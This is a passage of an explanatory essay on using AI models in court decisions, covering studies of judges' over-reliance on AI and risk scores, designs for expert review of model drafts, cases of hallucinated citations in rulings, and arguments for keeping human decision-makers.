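To measure speed, the researchers compared courts by the share of their judges who had received the assistant and targeted training in March 2024. They estimate that judges in a court where 20% had received both resolved 1,848 more cases over the year, equal to 6.3% of the average court's 29,200. Judges in the targeted group didn't report working longer hours.

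The size of this effect is hard to believe. If all the extra cases came from the trained judges, each of them resolved about 32% more. The average judge in the study decided about 27 cases a week, so that would be eight or nine extra cases a week, even though judges typically sent the tool only about five prompts. The judges may have used what they learned with other AI tools, or passed it on to colleagues. Or courts where many judges volunteered may have been improving for other reasons, although the researchers found that courts with more and fewer trained judges looked similar beforehand. Their estimate that the assistant saves $38.50 for every dollar spent depends on the same figure.

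Mehmood and colleagues checked quality in two ways, the first of which was counting appeals. Appeals averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases and fell very slightly in courts with more trained judges, which is some evidence that judges were not rushing. But a losing party may let a wrong decision stand because appealing costs too much, and it will take years to learn how many of the appeals succeed.

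The researchers also assessed the judges' writing. They collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted during the courses and had GPT-5-mini compare each judge's earlier and later ones. The model rated the later opinion better about 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% of the time for the control group. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers compared a sample of the same pairs. They agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time.

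This is weak evidence of better judgments. The difference is only marginally significant on one test and not significant on a stricter one. Later opinions by judges with the assistant also contained more AI-written text, which model graders tend to favor. Length and readability barely changed. The estimated number of references to statutes and precedents fell by about three per opinion, from a control average of about seven. The decline was not significant in either training group alone, but it was in a joint test of the two (p = 0.037), so it would be worth checking whether the assistant leads judges to cite less law.

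Nobody checked whether the decisions were legally correct or counted how many of the assistant's errors ended up in them, so the experiment can't be used to calculate an over-reliance rate. In the control group, 55% of judges said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week, so the experiment compares a purpose-built assistant with whatever AI tools, if any, the control judges had found for themselves.

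### Judges and risk scores

Older evidence on how well judges correct an algorithm comes from risk scores, which some courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a hearing. Unlike language models, most of these scores are simple formulas based on a few facts, such as age, current charges and criminal record. The judge sees a recommendation and can ignore it.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a randomized trial of algorithmic risk scores with real judges, which its researchers believe is the first. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial had a sample of 1,891, and judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending didn't differ significantly from those of judges who hadn't seen them.

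Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) later reanalyzed the trial and added the missing comparison between the judges and the tool alone. The tool made more errors than the judges, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often. Judges did equally well with and without the tool, but they prevented some of its mistakes. A court that knew only that judges did equally well either way might have wrongly concluded that it could safely leave the decision to the tool.

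Judges in another American city did much worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail cases, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. According to the working-paper version, the other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

Both groups of judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, only the better judges seem to have used it well. They were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will cause trouble before trial. The study covered only 62 judges, so this explanation is tentative.

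Overrides can also introduce bias. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky ignored a tool's recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The bail reform that included the tool increased racial disparities and didn't increase releases overall. In Virginia, by contrast, following a tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, and judges reduced this harm by departing from it. Worledge and colleagues tested the Default Assistant for bias by changing defendants' names, and its accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. But they tested the tool without reviewers, who might still override it more often for some groups.

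A recommendation can influence judges even if it gives them no new information. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a period when bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations made mistakes less damaging for judges, who could point to the recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime. Someone reviewing a language model's answers might approve a doubtful one for the same reason.

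How judges use risk scores is a limited guide to how they would use language models. A judge can easily disregard a number, but may find a fluent draft with reasons and citations more persuasive, so language models may cause more over-reliance than risk scores do. Many of their errors should be easier to correct, though, because a reviewer who doubts a detail, such as the date of a last payment, can check it in the case file. A judge cannot check in advance whether a defendant will reoffend, and if the defendant is jailed, nobody learns whether they would have reoffended if released.

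### Whether review is a formality

Critics often object that human review only makes automated decisions look respectable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes two rulings in which the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing on the ground that judges kept discretion over how to use them. That discretion offers defendants little protection if judges don't use it well.

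The evidence doesn't support the simplest version of the objection, that reviewers approve whatever the machine produces. Judges in the bail trial departed from 30% of recommendations, and the law students corrected most of the Default Assistant's mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign of over-reliance on risk scores, and the tool's influence in Virginia declined over time.

Frequent overrides aren't evidence of useful review, however, unless the catch rate is much higher than the spoil rate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a non-legal experiment in which the advice was right 75% of the time, gives figures that can be compared with the law students':

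| | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| ***When Modalities (Dis)Agree*** | 39% | 28% |
| **Law students with the Default Assistant** | More than 50% | About 3–7% |

The participants in the first experiment were willing to disagree, but about two-thirds of their overrides replaced good advice. Accepting all the advice would have made them right 75% of the time, and their overrides reduced that to 64% at most. Richer interfaces made people follow the advice more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. The students were far more selective in their overrides. Their range is an estimate based on the published accuracy figures and the statement that they caught most mistakes.

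The more serious problem is that reviewers may step in without improving the result, as happened with most of the bail judges' overrides. The students did a little better. Even a small improvement could be worth having, because with seven requirements per request and up to 30,000 requests a year, lowering the error rate by one percentage point would prevent up to 2,100 errors a year. But the experiment was too small to establish that the students' improvement was real, and a court would have to weigh any improvement against the time reviewers spend.

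None of these experiments tested expert review of a language model's legal decisions. The default-judgment experiment tested review by novices, the Pakistan experiment gave judges an assistant, and the bail studies involved a different kind of tool. Other legal experiments also relied mostly on students. Worledge and colleagues cite one in which 206 law students worked 30% faster when AI highlighted passages in legal complaints, with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries brought no benefit. In another, four software lawyers saved a lot of time, but the researchers didn't measure the change in accuracy.

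The most useful experiment not yet done would give the planted-error test to experienced court attorneys and untrained clerks, under the court's real time limits. It could also vary when reviewers see the model's answer, since the timing may change how much they rely on it.

Nobody has measured over-reliance when judges review a model's proposed sentence or its view of a contested case, so those tasks would need their own tests. For draft judgments, experts could grade the final versions blind. Over-reliance can't be calculated where the law allows several outcomes, but a court can still give different judges different model proposals for the same case and measure how much the proposals change their decisions.

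## Arranging the expert's work

Courts are already adopting these tools, so they have to decide how experts and models should share the work before anyone has tested which way is best. They have to settle who acts first, what the expert sees, and who signs the decision. Most of the options are versions of these five:

| Arrangement | Who acts first | What the expert sees | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
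| **Judge decides, model drafts** | Judge | The file, then a draft that supports the judge's decision | Judge |
| **Model drafts, judge edits** | Model | A draft ruling and the file | Judge |
| **Model proposes, expert validates** | Model, in stages | Each stage of the analysis, then a proposed outcome | Expert |
| **Non-expert checks, expert takes the rest** | Model, then a clerk | Only the files that the clerk passes on | Clerk or expert |
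| **Experts write instructions and audit** | Experts, then the model | A sample of the model's decisions | The court, usually with no expert check |

### The judge decides and the model drafts

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, usually prepares for a hearing by giving the filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline and a list of the parties' claims. Wu (2026) reports in The Washington Post that Rodriguez may also ask the tool for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling, but only after he has decided the case.

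The judge still has to read and think about the case, so this arrangement saves less time than the others. Rodriguez estimates that a timeline alone would take a law clerk 30 minutes to an hour. The model can't sway the judge with a proposed outcome, but what it leaves out of the timeline can still have some influence.

A model's draft is harder to check than it seems. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) cites a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided cases and then asked a model to justify the result. The model's arguments always supported the judge's decision, so judges could easily overlook errors that favored it. Writing the reasons for a decision also tests it, because a judge who can't find good ones may reconsider. Judges who have a model write the reasons may lose that test, since the model can write plausible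 reasons for either side.

It is a warning sign if a judge never changes a decision after seeing the model's draft. The court can check for this by having judges record their decisions before drafting starts. A judge can also ask the model to draft the opposite ruling. If that draft is just as convincing, the case probably needs more thought.

### The model drafts and the judge edits

The Los Angeles court is testing this arrangement with Learned Hand's tool. According to CalMatters, six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly for research, summaries of motions and help with tentative rulings, which a judge can revise after hearing the parties. The contract is worth about $314,000. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement, and seven attorneys there use the tool mainly for research memos and not for tentative rulings.

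The Los Angeles court plans to evaluate the tool every quarter by the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research and sound analysis. It has not published any results. A spokesperson told CalMatters that the court tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, although the contract allows tests on live cases. The spokesperson also said the court is at least several months from using such a tool.

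Testing the tool on motions already decided protects the parties and lets the court compare each draft with the real ruling. But it can't show whether the draft would have influenced the judge, who ruled without it. One Los Angeles judge fears that courts will "get stuck to that initial analysis" if the tool drafts tentative decisions on claims of racial bias in criminal cases. To measure this influence, the court would have to give some judges a draft and others none.

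A model can draft a decision with little effort, but checking the draft properly can take as long as writing it. Schlegel (2025), in *AI in Chambers*, a guide by an appellate judge, suggests that trial judges start with routine motions that have few filings. That makes sense because the judge can then read everything the model read. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, points out that when a court adopts AI because it is short of time, its staff also have little time to verify the output.

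The parties' lawyers can do some of the checking. Ehrlich, who argues appeals in California, describes an appeal court in Riverside that sends the parties a tentative opinion in every case, a month or two before oral argument. The judges sometimes discuss the opinion as though none of them had helped to write it, probably because a research attorney wrote most of it. If a model wrote the draft, lawyers on both sides would still have a strong reason to find its mistakes before the opinion took effect. But this check fails in unanswered debt cases, where nobody argues for the defendant.

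If judges approve drafts without checking them, the override rate will be suspiciously low. A court can estimate what the rate should be:

expected override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × s

Here *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *s* the spoil rate. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, and judges correct 80% of its errors and spoil 2% of its right answers, they will override it in 9.8% of cases. An override rate of 1% would mean that the model is much better than the court thought or that the judges are missing most of its errors. The court can find out which by auditing the approved drafts. It should count as overrides only changes to the outcome, the amount or the legal ground, because a judge can rewrite every paragraph without questioning the result.

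### The model proposes and an expert validates

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private dispute resolution, has a more structured process. It announced in American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) that parties could use its AI arbitrator in construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. Both parties have to agree to it. The steps, as set out in American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, are roughly these:

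1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authority. The model summarizes them, and the parties correct the summaries.
2. The model produces a timeline and an account of the claims and key issues, and the parties comment on it.
3. A human arbitrator edits the model's summaries of the key issues, then gives feedback on its analysis of each one.
4. The model drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues.

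Working in stages lets the arbitrator correct a badly framed issue before the rest of the analysis depends on it. The parties can also catch factual mistakes early. But they never see the model's legal analysis or the draft award, so the arbitrator must find any legal errors without their help. By the last step, the arbitrator has approved most of what the draft is based on and may be reluctant to reopen it. Showing the parties the draft, as the Riverside appeal court does, would add a check with little extra work.

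The AAA advertises decisions that are 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. It gave similar figures in October 2025, before the launch, and the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributes them to "early testing." Quinn Emanuel's law firm newsletter *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not issued its first award as of March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* gives a larger AAA estimate of the time saved, a 40–50% reduction from 60–75 days to 30–45 days. None of these figures measures whether the awards are correct or how often arbitrators change the drafts.

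An arbitrator's signature doesn't prove that anyone checked the award. In August 2025, in a case unconnected with the AAA, an arbitrator in Quebec dismissed a claim against a public health agency. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the award cited five sources that did not exist (three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award) and a real decision that did not support the point. Looking up the sources would have exposed the first five at once. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that a court overturned the award in April 2026 because the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power."

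Review times can reveal this kind of failure. At a minute per page, an average Los Angeles debt file takes 55 minutes to read. A research attorney who has four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements has less than 20 seconds for each. That may be enough to open a link and confirm a date, but not to find a document that the model overlooked. The court should therefore decide what the review is meant to catch, then work out the minimum time a reviewer would need to catch it. A longer review time doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful, because a file can be open without anyone reading it.

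### A non-expert checks the simple requirements

California courts used a version of this arrangement long before language models. Clerks granted simple default judgments and passed the others to a judge. No court seems to have published an account of using a model this way.

In a debt case, the model would mark each requirement and link to the page it relied on. A clerk would then check the address, the arithmetic and whether each required document is in the file. The clerk would send a research attorney any file in which they disagreed with the model, couldn't read a page, or found a question of legal interpretation, such as whether a sworn declaration is good enough evidence. The clerk would approve the rest under rules set by the court.

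A clerk's time costs less than an attorney's, but the clerk has to open every file. The main risk is that the clerk and the model both overlook the same problem, because then no attorney sees the file. You can't tell whether this is happening from the number of files the clerk sends to an attorney, because a clerk who sends 3% may be careless or may have had few files with problems that month.

The best way to test clerks is to mix files with planted errors into their normal work and remove those files before anything is issued. If clerks correct wrong dates but approve files that omit one of the debt's owners, the court should have attorneys check the chain of owners. The court can also give clerks random batches of files and compare how many each clerk passes on, since large differences suggest that the instructions are unclear.

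### Experts write the instructions and audit samples

Experts can also put most of their effort into setting up and maintaining the system, and check only a sample of its decisions. They decide some test files, turn their reasons into instructions for the model, and update the instructions when an audit finds a mistake or the law changes.

The development of the AAA's tool is a partial example. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, Pipkin, a construction arbitrator, describes joining a group of experienced construction lawyers in 2025 to test the tool's outputs and the logic of each step. The developers used the group's feedback week after week, and Pipkin went from skeptic to supporter. This favorable account appears on the AAA's own website and gives no error rates. The AAA still has a human arbitrator review every award.

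Without that last check, most decisions take effect before any expert has seen them. Auditing samples is therefore the cheapest of the five arrangements per file, but also the most dangerous when the instructions are wrong, because the model will repeat the mistake in every similar case. Two signs of trouble are a rising error rate in the audits and a change in the law with no matching change to the instructions. The court can spot the second by keeping a dated list of changes to both the law and the instructions.

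### Review that existed on paper

Two federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after their staff had used AI. Judge Julien Neals's court in New Jersey had issued an opinion on June 30 in a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix, a drug company. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers reported errors in it, which Grassley (2025), chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, lists in a letter to Neals. The opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that nobody had alleged they made, and others to court decisions that did not contain them. It also said that judges in earlier cases had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them.

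Neals (2025) explains that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, which chambers policy prohibited. Every draft was supposed to go through several levels of review, including citation checks, but the court had filed an early draft by mistake.

Wingate (2025), a federal judge in Mississippi, gives a very similar explanation for an order of July 20. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it from public information on the docket. Here too, the draft had skipped the several levels of review that the judge's chambers required. Wingate replaced the order on July 23 after the defendants' lawyers asked for a correction.

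These are the judges' own accounts, but they show that a written review process doesn't ensure that drafts get reviewed. The usual warning signs, override rates and review times, would not have revealed the problem because the drafts never reached the reviewers. A court would need to look for orders on the docket that have no record of a completed review. Better still, its filing software could block any order without one.

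Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches the judge. Staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. This is a simple and effective check for invented cases, because they won't be in the database, but it can't reveal a missing precedent. Neals has put the ban on AI in writing, which makes it clearer, but the intern had already ignored both the spoken ban and the law school's policy. Neither judge describes a technical barrier that would stop someone from filing the wrong draft again.

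### How the screen affects the check

Links to the case file make many errors easier to catch, because finding the right page without them can take a long time. Rodriguez (2026) notes that searching for a party's name would turn up nearly every document in a case, so he had an electronic evidence company index the files. Schlegel told ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that AI saves time searching long case records because the results cite directly to the record. Learned Hand promises that every output will link to its source in the case file.

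A link shows that a source exists but not that it is the right one. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, asked a Westlaw AI tool to compare several states' laws on open government meetings. For Pennsylvania, it instead analyzed a law on funding municipal pensions. A clerk who opened the link would have found a real statute. Some reviewers would probably stop there, since the physicians followed more wrong advice when it came with a citation. The screen could ask the reviewer to mark the words that support the answer, which is harder to do without reading the source.

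Links also can't show what the model never read. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 to find objections to a federal agency's repeal of its environmental rules and judge whether the agency had answered them. The agency had received 88,800 comments. In 18 minutes, the model went through about 1,200 pages of them and wrote a well-organized memo with quotations and precise citations. Ho and Martin discovered only by examining the model's steps that it had retrieved just the top ten results for each search. The memo could therefore have missed an objection raised by only one environmental group, even if every link worked.

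Williams thinks a reviewer can find this kind of error only by redoing the work. The screen can make that easier by showing the search terms, the number of results and the documents the model didn't open. A separate search can also help. Ho and Martin had a Stanford system called STARA repeat a survey from a 2010 Supreme Court dissent, in which Justice Stephen Breyer listed federal officials who can be removed only for cause. In under an hour, it found 93% of the officials on the 43-page list and at least eight more who plausibly belonged there.

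Nielsen and colleagues object to chat windows because showing one answer from one model hides how much the answers vary, and even a bad or random answer can influence the reader. They suggest showing several answers side by side and highlighting where they overlap. For long documents, they suggest keeping the full text on screen and highlighting the important parts, so the reader can still see what a summary would leave out. In the experiment with 206 law students, highlights saved time but summaries did not.

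The screen can also hide the model's answer until the reviewer has entered their own. This takes longer, because the reviewer must work out an answer instead of approving one. The extra time is probably worth it for questions that need judgment, such as whether evidence is good enough, but not for copying an address. Recording both answers also lets the court measure how much reviewers over-rely on the model.

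### Staffing the review

Suppose a court uses a model on 10,000 files a year. Warning signals and fixed rules flag 12% of them for an expert, and the court audits 2% of the rest:

| | Files | Hours at 45 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,200 | 900 |
| **Audited (2% of 8,800)** | 176 | 132 |
| **Total** | 1,376 | 1,032 |

If an attorney has 1,500 hours a year for this work, the court needs about 0.7 of an attorney. Reviewing every file would take 7,500 hours, or five attorneys. Each extra percentage point of flagged files adds about 74 hours.

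The audit is small. If all 176 files are correct, the court can be 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged files is below about 1.7%, so there could still be about 150 wrong decisions a year. Whether this is acceptable depends on the court's threshold for review.

The total also leaves out the work of checking the reviewers. Planting errors in 100 files would add 75 hours of review time, and having a second attorney independently decide a tenth of the flagged files would add 90. If two experts each spend three hours on the instructions every quarter, that adds another 24 hours a year. This brings the total to 1,221 hours, 18% more than the original figure.

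If a clerk spent ten minutes on each of the 8,624 files that no attorney sees, the work would take 1,437 hours, which is more than the attorneys' hours combined. Before paying for this, the court should test whether clerks correct more errors than they introduce.

The yearly total assumes that flagged files arrive evenly. In an average month, the court has about 115 reviews, which take 86 hours. If a new statute doubles the share of flagged files, the court has about 213 reviews that month. The same staff would have only 24 minutes for each review instead of 45, just when the model is least reliable. A court should plan for this by letting files wait or by borrowing attorneys. Otherwise, reviewers will probably read less of each file but still appear to be doing well, judging by the number of reviews they complete.

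### Training new experts

All five arrangements depend on people who know the work well enough to notice when the model is wrong. Rodriguez, who drafts with AI in areas he knows well, has been a federal judge for more than 20 years. Research attorneys in Los Angeles learn by handling hundreds of files and getting feedback from judges. If a model takes over the routine files, new attorneys will lose much of that practice.

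Experts who see only flagged files would also learn from an unusual set of cases. They may come to expect a defect in every file and reject sound requests. They may also never learn what a normal chain of owners looks like, which would make a missing owner harder to notice.

The damage would appear slowly, because today's reviewers learned the work before courts used the model. A court could run the system successfully for ten years and then find that it has nobody to replace those reviewers. The court can watch for this by comparing how many planted errors new and experienced reviewers catch.

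The problem can be exaggerated. Much routine work is repetitive, and people probably learn less from the 300th debt file than from the 30th. Models can also help people learn by explaining an unfamiliar rule or producing practice files. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some judges and law professors see more to gain from embracing AI than from a ban like Neals's. But using a tool well is a different skill from knowing the law. The AAA trains its arbitrators to review AI-generated analysis even though they already have long careers.

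The simplest solution is to keep some routine work for people. A new attorney could decide 300 closed files without the model and compare each answer with the one that experienced attorneys agreed on. At 45 minutes each, the files would take 225 hours, or between five and six weeks of full-time work. That is a lot of time, but the new attorney would get feedback on every file, and their mistakes wouldn't affect the parties.

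New attorneys could also decide the 176 audit files before seeing the model's answer. An experienced attorney would have to decide them as well, because a trainee may miss the same things as the model and make the error rate look lower than it is. Having two attorneys decide each file adds another 132 hours a year. Experienced reviewers should also decide some ordinary files unaided, since they may lose the habit of reading a whole file if they only check a model's work.

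## Reasons for a human decision apart from accuracy, and the rules that follow

Reviewing flagged files, auditing the rest and training new attorneys all cost money, and a court might ask whether it would still need to pay for them if the model were as accurate as the court's experts. Review could still remove errors if the model and the experts made different mistakes. To isolate the other reasons for review, this section assumes that it no longer changes the error rate.

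*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines most of these other reasons and concludes that none supports a general right to a human decision. The article predates ChatGPT and is mainly about tools that predict outcomes such as reoffending from large numbers of past cases. It leaves out many matters that courts now resolve by trial. Language models can produce a ruling in almost any kind of case, so the arguments now matter for many more decisions.

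### Someone to answer for the decision

An appeal court can reverse a judge's bad decision, and a disciplinary body can punish a judge who neglects the work, but nobody can punish a model. Quebec's courts adopted guidelines on judges' use of AI in 2026. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) quotes the courts' view that generative AI has "neither judgment nor conscience" and is accountable to no one.

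The best reply is that the people who choose, test and run the system can answer for it. If a hospital's blood analyzer gives wrong results, the hospital is responsible, even though no doctor repeated the tests by hand. A chief judge could take responsibility for a model in the same way, and could do more about a recurring error than a research attorney who sees one file at a time.

Judges are also less accountable as individuals than the argument assumes. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, Phillips sued a Nevada state judge for allegedly leaving a ruling entirely to AI. American judges are generally immune from civil lawsuits over their judicial acts, but Phillips argued that a ruling no judge had made couldn't be a judicial act. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* (2026) reports that a federal judge, Gloria Navarro, rejected his argument in August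 2026. Navarro didn't decide whether the state judge had used AI, or whether judges may use it this way. A losing party can still appeal, but under this ruling they can't sue the judge, even if AI made the whole decision.

According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its answer. If they aren't, an appeal court that examines those reasons isn't examining the basis for the decision. But the war-crimes experiment showed that some human rulings have the same problem.

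Accountability is therefore a good reason to name a person who answers for the model's decisions and can stop them, but a weaker reason to have someone check each one. A court that does make a reviewer responsible for every decision has to give that person enough time to change it. Otherwise, a research attorney with four minutes per file will take the blame for errors they had no real chance to find.

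### A hearing from someone who might change their mind

*Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) describes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's argument that due process entitles a party to have another person listen to their arguments and respond in good faith. On his view, a model doesn't provide that even if it follows every procedure perfectly.

A hearing also lets people supply missing facts. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only because "one conscientious human being" looked into it. Her case is a strong reason to let people correct the record, but only because corrections make decisions more accurate. If accuracy is equal, the remaining reason for a hearing is the value of being heard even when it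 doesn't change the result.

Huq doubts that this is worth much in courts and agencies that handle large numbers of cases. An official there may form an impression of someone in minutes, discuss their failings in public, or simply dislike them, and a machine does none of these things. A defendant who knows no law may find criminal procedure as baffling as an algorithm. The wish for a human decision-maker might be "little more than an aesthetic preference," and the next generation may not share it.

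That seems too dismissive. Someone who is about to lose their home wants to know that a person considered what they had to say, and if many hearings are bad, that is a reason to improve them. There is also some evidence of practical benefits. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links being heard by an official to obeying the law afterwards, although Huq notes that later work has challenged this.

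The bigger problem with expert review is that it doesn't give the parties a hearing. A research attorney who checks a model's answer against the file doesn't hear from anyone. If parties deserve to be heard, the court has to let them speak or write to someone who can change the outcome. That person doesn't always have to be a lawyer, as juries show.

A human listener can also show mercy, for instance to the benefits applicant who missed the deadline while in intensive care. Huq points out that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it, but a system in which an official may refuse mercy still differs from one in which nobody can grant it. A court can keep mercy possible by letting people ask a judge for an exception where the law allows one, without requiring the judge to review all the other cases.

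### Choosing between answers in open cases

When the law allows two answers, neither is more accurate than the other. Posner said of such close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

This preference is odd if taken literally, because a coin is equally random whoever flips it. The important part is the arguing, because when a judge makes the choice, other judges can disagree with it, scholars can criticize it, and a legislature can change the law in response. But people could argue about a model's choice too, so Posner needs another reason for a person to make the choice.

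One possible reason for a human decision is that law written by a machine might not be law in the full sense, even if it copied human legal reasoning perfectly. This is the "hard problem" in the title of Avery's essay. In surgery or mathematics, most people care only about the result, but law's authority may depend on people having argued it out in institutions that others recognize. Avery leaves the question open, and also observes that we treat an opinion as law once a human judge has signed it. If a signature is enough, this argument doesn't require the judge to have done much thinking.

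A more practical argument for human decisions is that disagreement among judges can bring an open question to a higher court. This argument doesn't depend on what law is. Suppose that 1,000 cases a year raise the same open question, and 50 judges decide 20 each. If 30 judges take one view and 20 take the other, 600 cases go one way and 400 the other. That is unfair to some of the parties, but lawyers will notice the conflict, somebody will appeal, and a higher court can settle the question. A single model might decide all 1,000 cases the same way. No conflict would appear, and the model's choice could become the rule without anyone deciding that it should. Crootof (2019) warns of this kind of danger in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*.

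The strongest reply is that 50 judges don't have to decide 1,000 cases to find an open question. The court could find many such questions by looking for disagreement between experts or between models. It could then send a few of the cases to judges and apply their answer to the rest, which would be cheaper and treat people more equally. The court would still need random audits to find open questions on which every model agreed.

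Even this reply leaves the choice to judges. *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, largely agrees with Huq and makes a similar exception for decisions that involve fundamental value choices. Legal expertise isn't enough for these cases, because a research attorney may understand the question as well as any judge but has no authority to settle it for everyone else.

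### What the public accepts

A court might also keep humans involved because people won't trust it otherwise. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions and found far fewer defective pipes. Public distrust can end a system that works, and giving in to it can leave people worse off.

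For legal decisions, the largest body of evidence comes from *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026). Across two experiments, 7,651 participants judged the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who saw an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

Participants thought the algorithm was less fair than the human. But a human with an algorithm's recommendation seemed as fair as a human alone, even when that person barely checked the recommendation. ACLE (2025), a law and economics center in Amsterdam, summarizes an earlier version of the study, which compared thorough and brief reviews and found that even a brief review was enough to remove the difference in perceived fairness.

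In the final version, adding a human closed the gap between human and robot courts completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. In the earlier version, the gap was smaller among Black participants than among white ones. Perhaps replacing a judge with a machine, or adding a judge back, matters less to people who have less trust in human judges. The published summaries report no test of this explanation.

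Hearings and explanations also affect how fair a decision seems. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision. Innovation Origins reports that human judges scored 4.4 out of 7 for fairness on average, and AI judges slightly below 4. An AI judge that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision seemed as fair as a human judge who did neither. That comparison favors the AI judge, but it suggests that a court could gain as much trust by listening and explaining as by adding a reviewer. Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024), an experiment with 4,250 participants, also found that giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer.

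All these experiments measure how fair a procedure seems to people who are asked to assess it. Someone whose own freedom or money is at stake may care much more about how carefully the reviewer read the file. A procedure can also seem fairer while its decisions get worse. Suppose a model errs in 5% of cases. A hurried judge catches 10% of its errors and spoils 1% of its right answers:

error rate after review = 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.45%

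The public would probably trust this court more than one that used the model alone, even though this court makes slightly more mistakes. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that token oversight can make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

Public acceptance is therefore a poor argument for careful review. A court that wanted only acceptance could have a judge glance at each decision, which would cost less than careful review. It would also be risky, because people may feel deceived if they later learn how little the judge did.

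### The case against required review

Review takes time, and the people waiting for a decision bear much of the burden. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to use AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits. The plan was meant to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes, with at least one human referee reviewing every recommendation.

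Suppose an agency has 3,000 hours of staff time a year and 5,000 people waiting for a ruling. The effect of the review time is then:

| Staff time per ruling | Rulings the staff could make | People still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| **3 hours** | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| **30 minutes** | 6,000 | 0 |
| **5 minutes** | 36,000 | 0 |

If the model is as accurate as the staff, 4,000 people in the table's first row go without a ruling, without any gain in accuracy, and some of them may be behind on their rent. But the table is also an argument against the five-minute review, because a 30-minute review would clear the same backlog.

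Coglianese points out in The Regulatory Review that some people already wait years for an agency's decision, or get perfunctory treatment from officials. They may well prefer a good automated system. The essay cites eBay, where customers who have used the automated dispute tool are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. A disputed purchase is much less serious than a lost income, but people clearly don't always insist on a human.

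The head of civil justice in England and Wales predicted in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026) that AI would make justice quicker and its cost more proportionate. However, Jones (2026) reports in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* that a review found justice systems measure AI's efficiency but not whether it helps people deal with their legal problems.

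Speed mainly helps whoever wants the decision. A quick ruling on unemployment benefits helps the applicant, while a quick default judgment helps the debt buyer, who can start collecting from the defendant sooner. The delay caused by review is therefore a much stronger argument against reviewing benefit claims than against reviewing debt files.

Required review can also make decisions less consistent. Huq's example is the federal sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm. In 2005, the US Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow them. One study found that differences between judges then doubled. A defendant assigned a harsh judge could expect a sentence up to six months longer.

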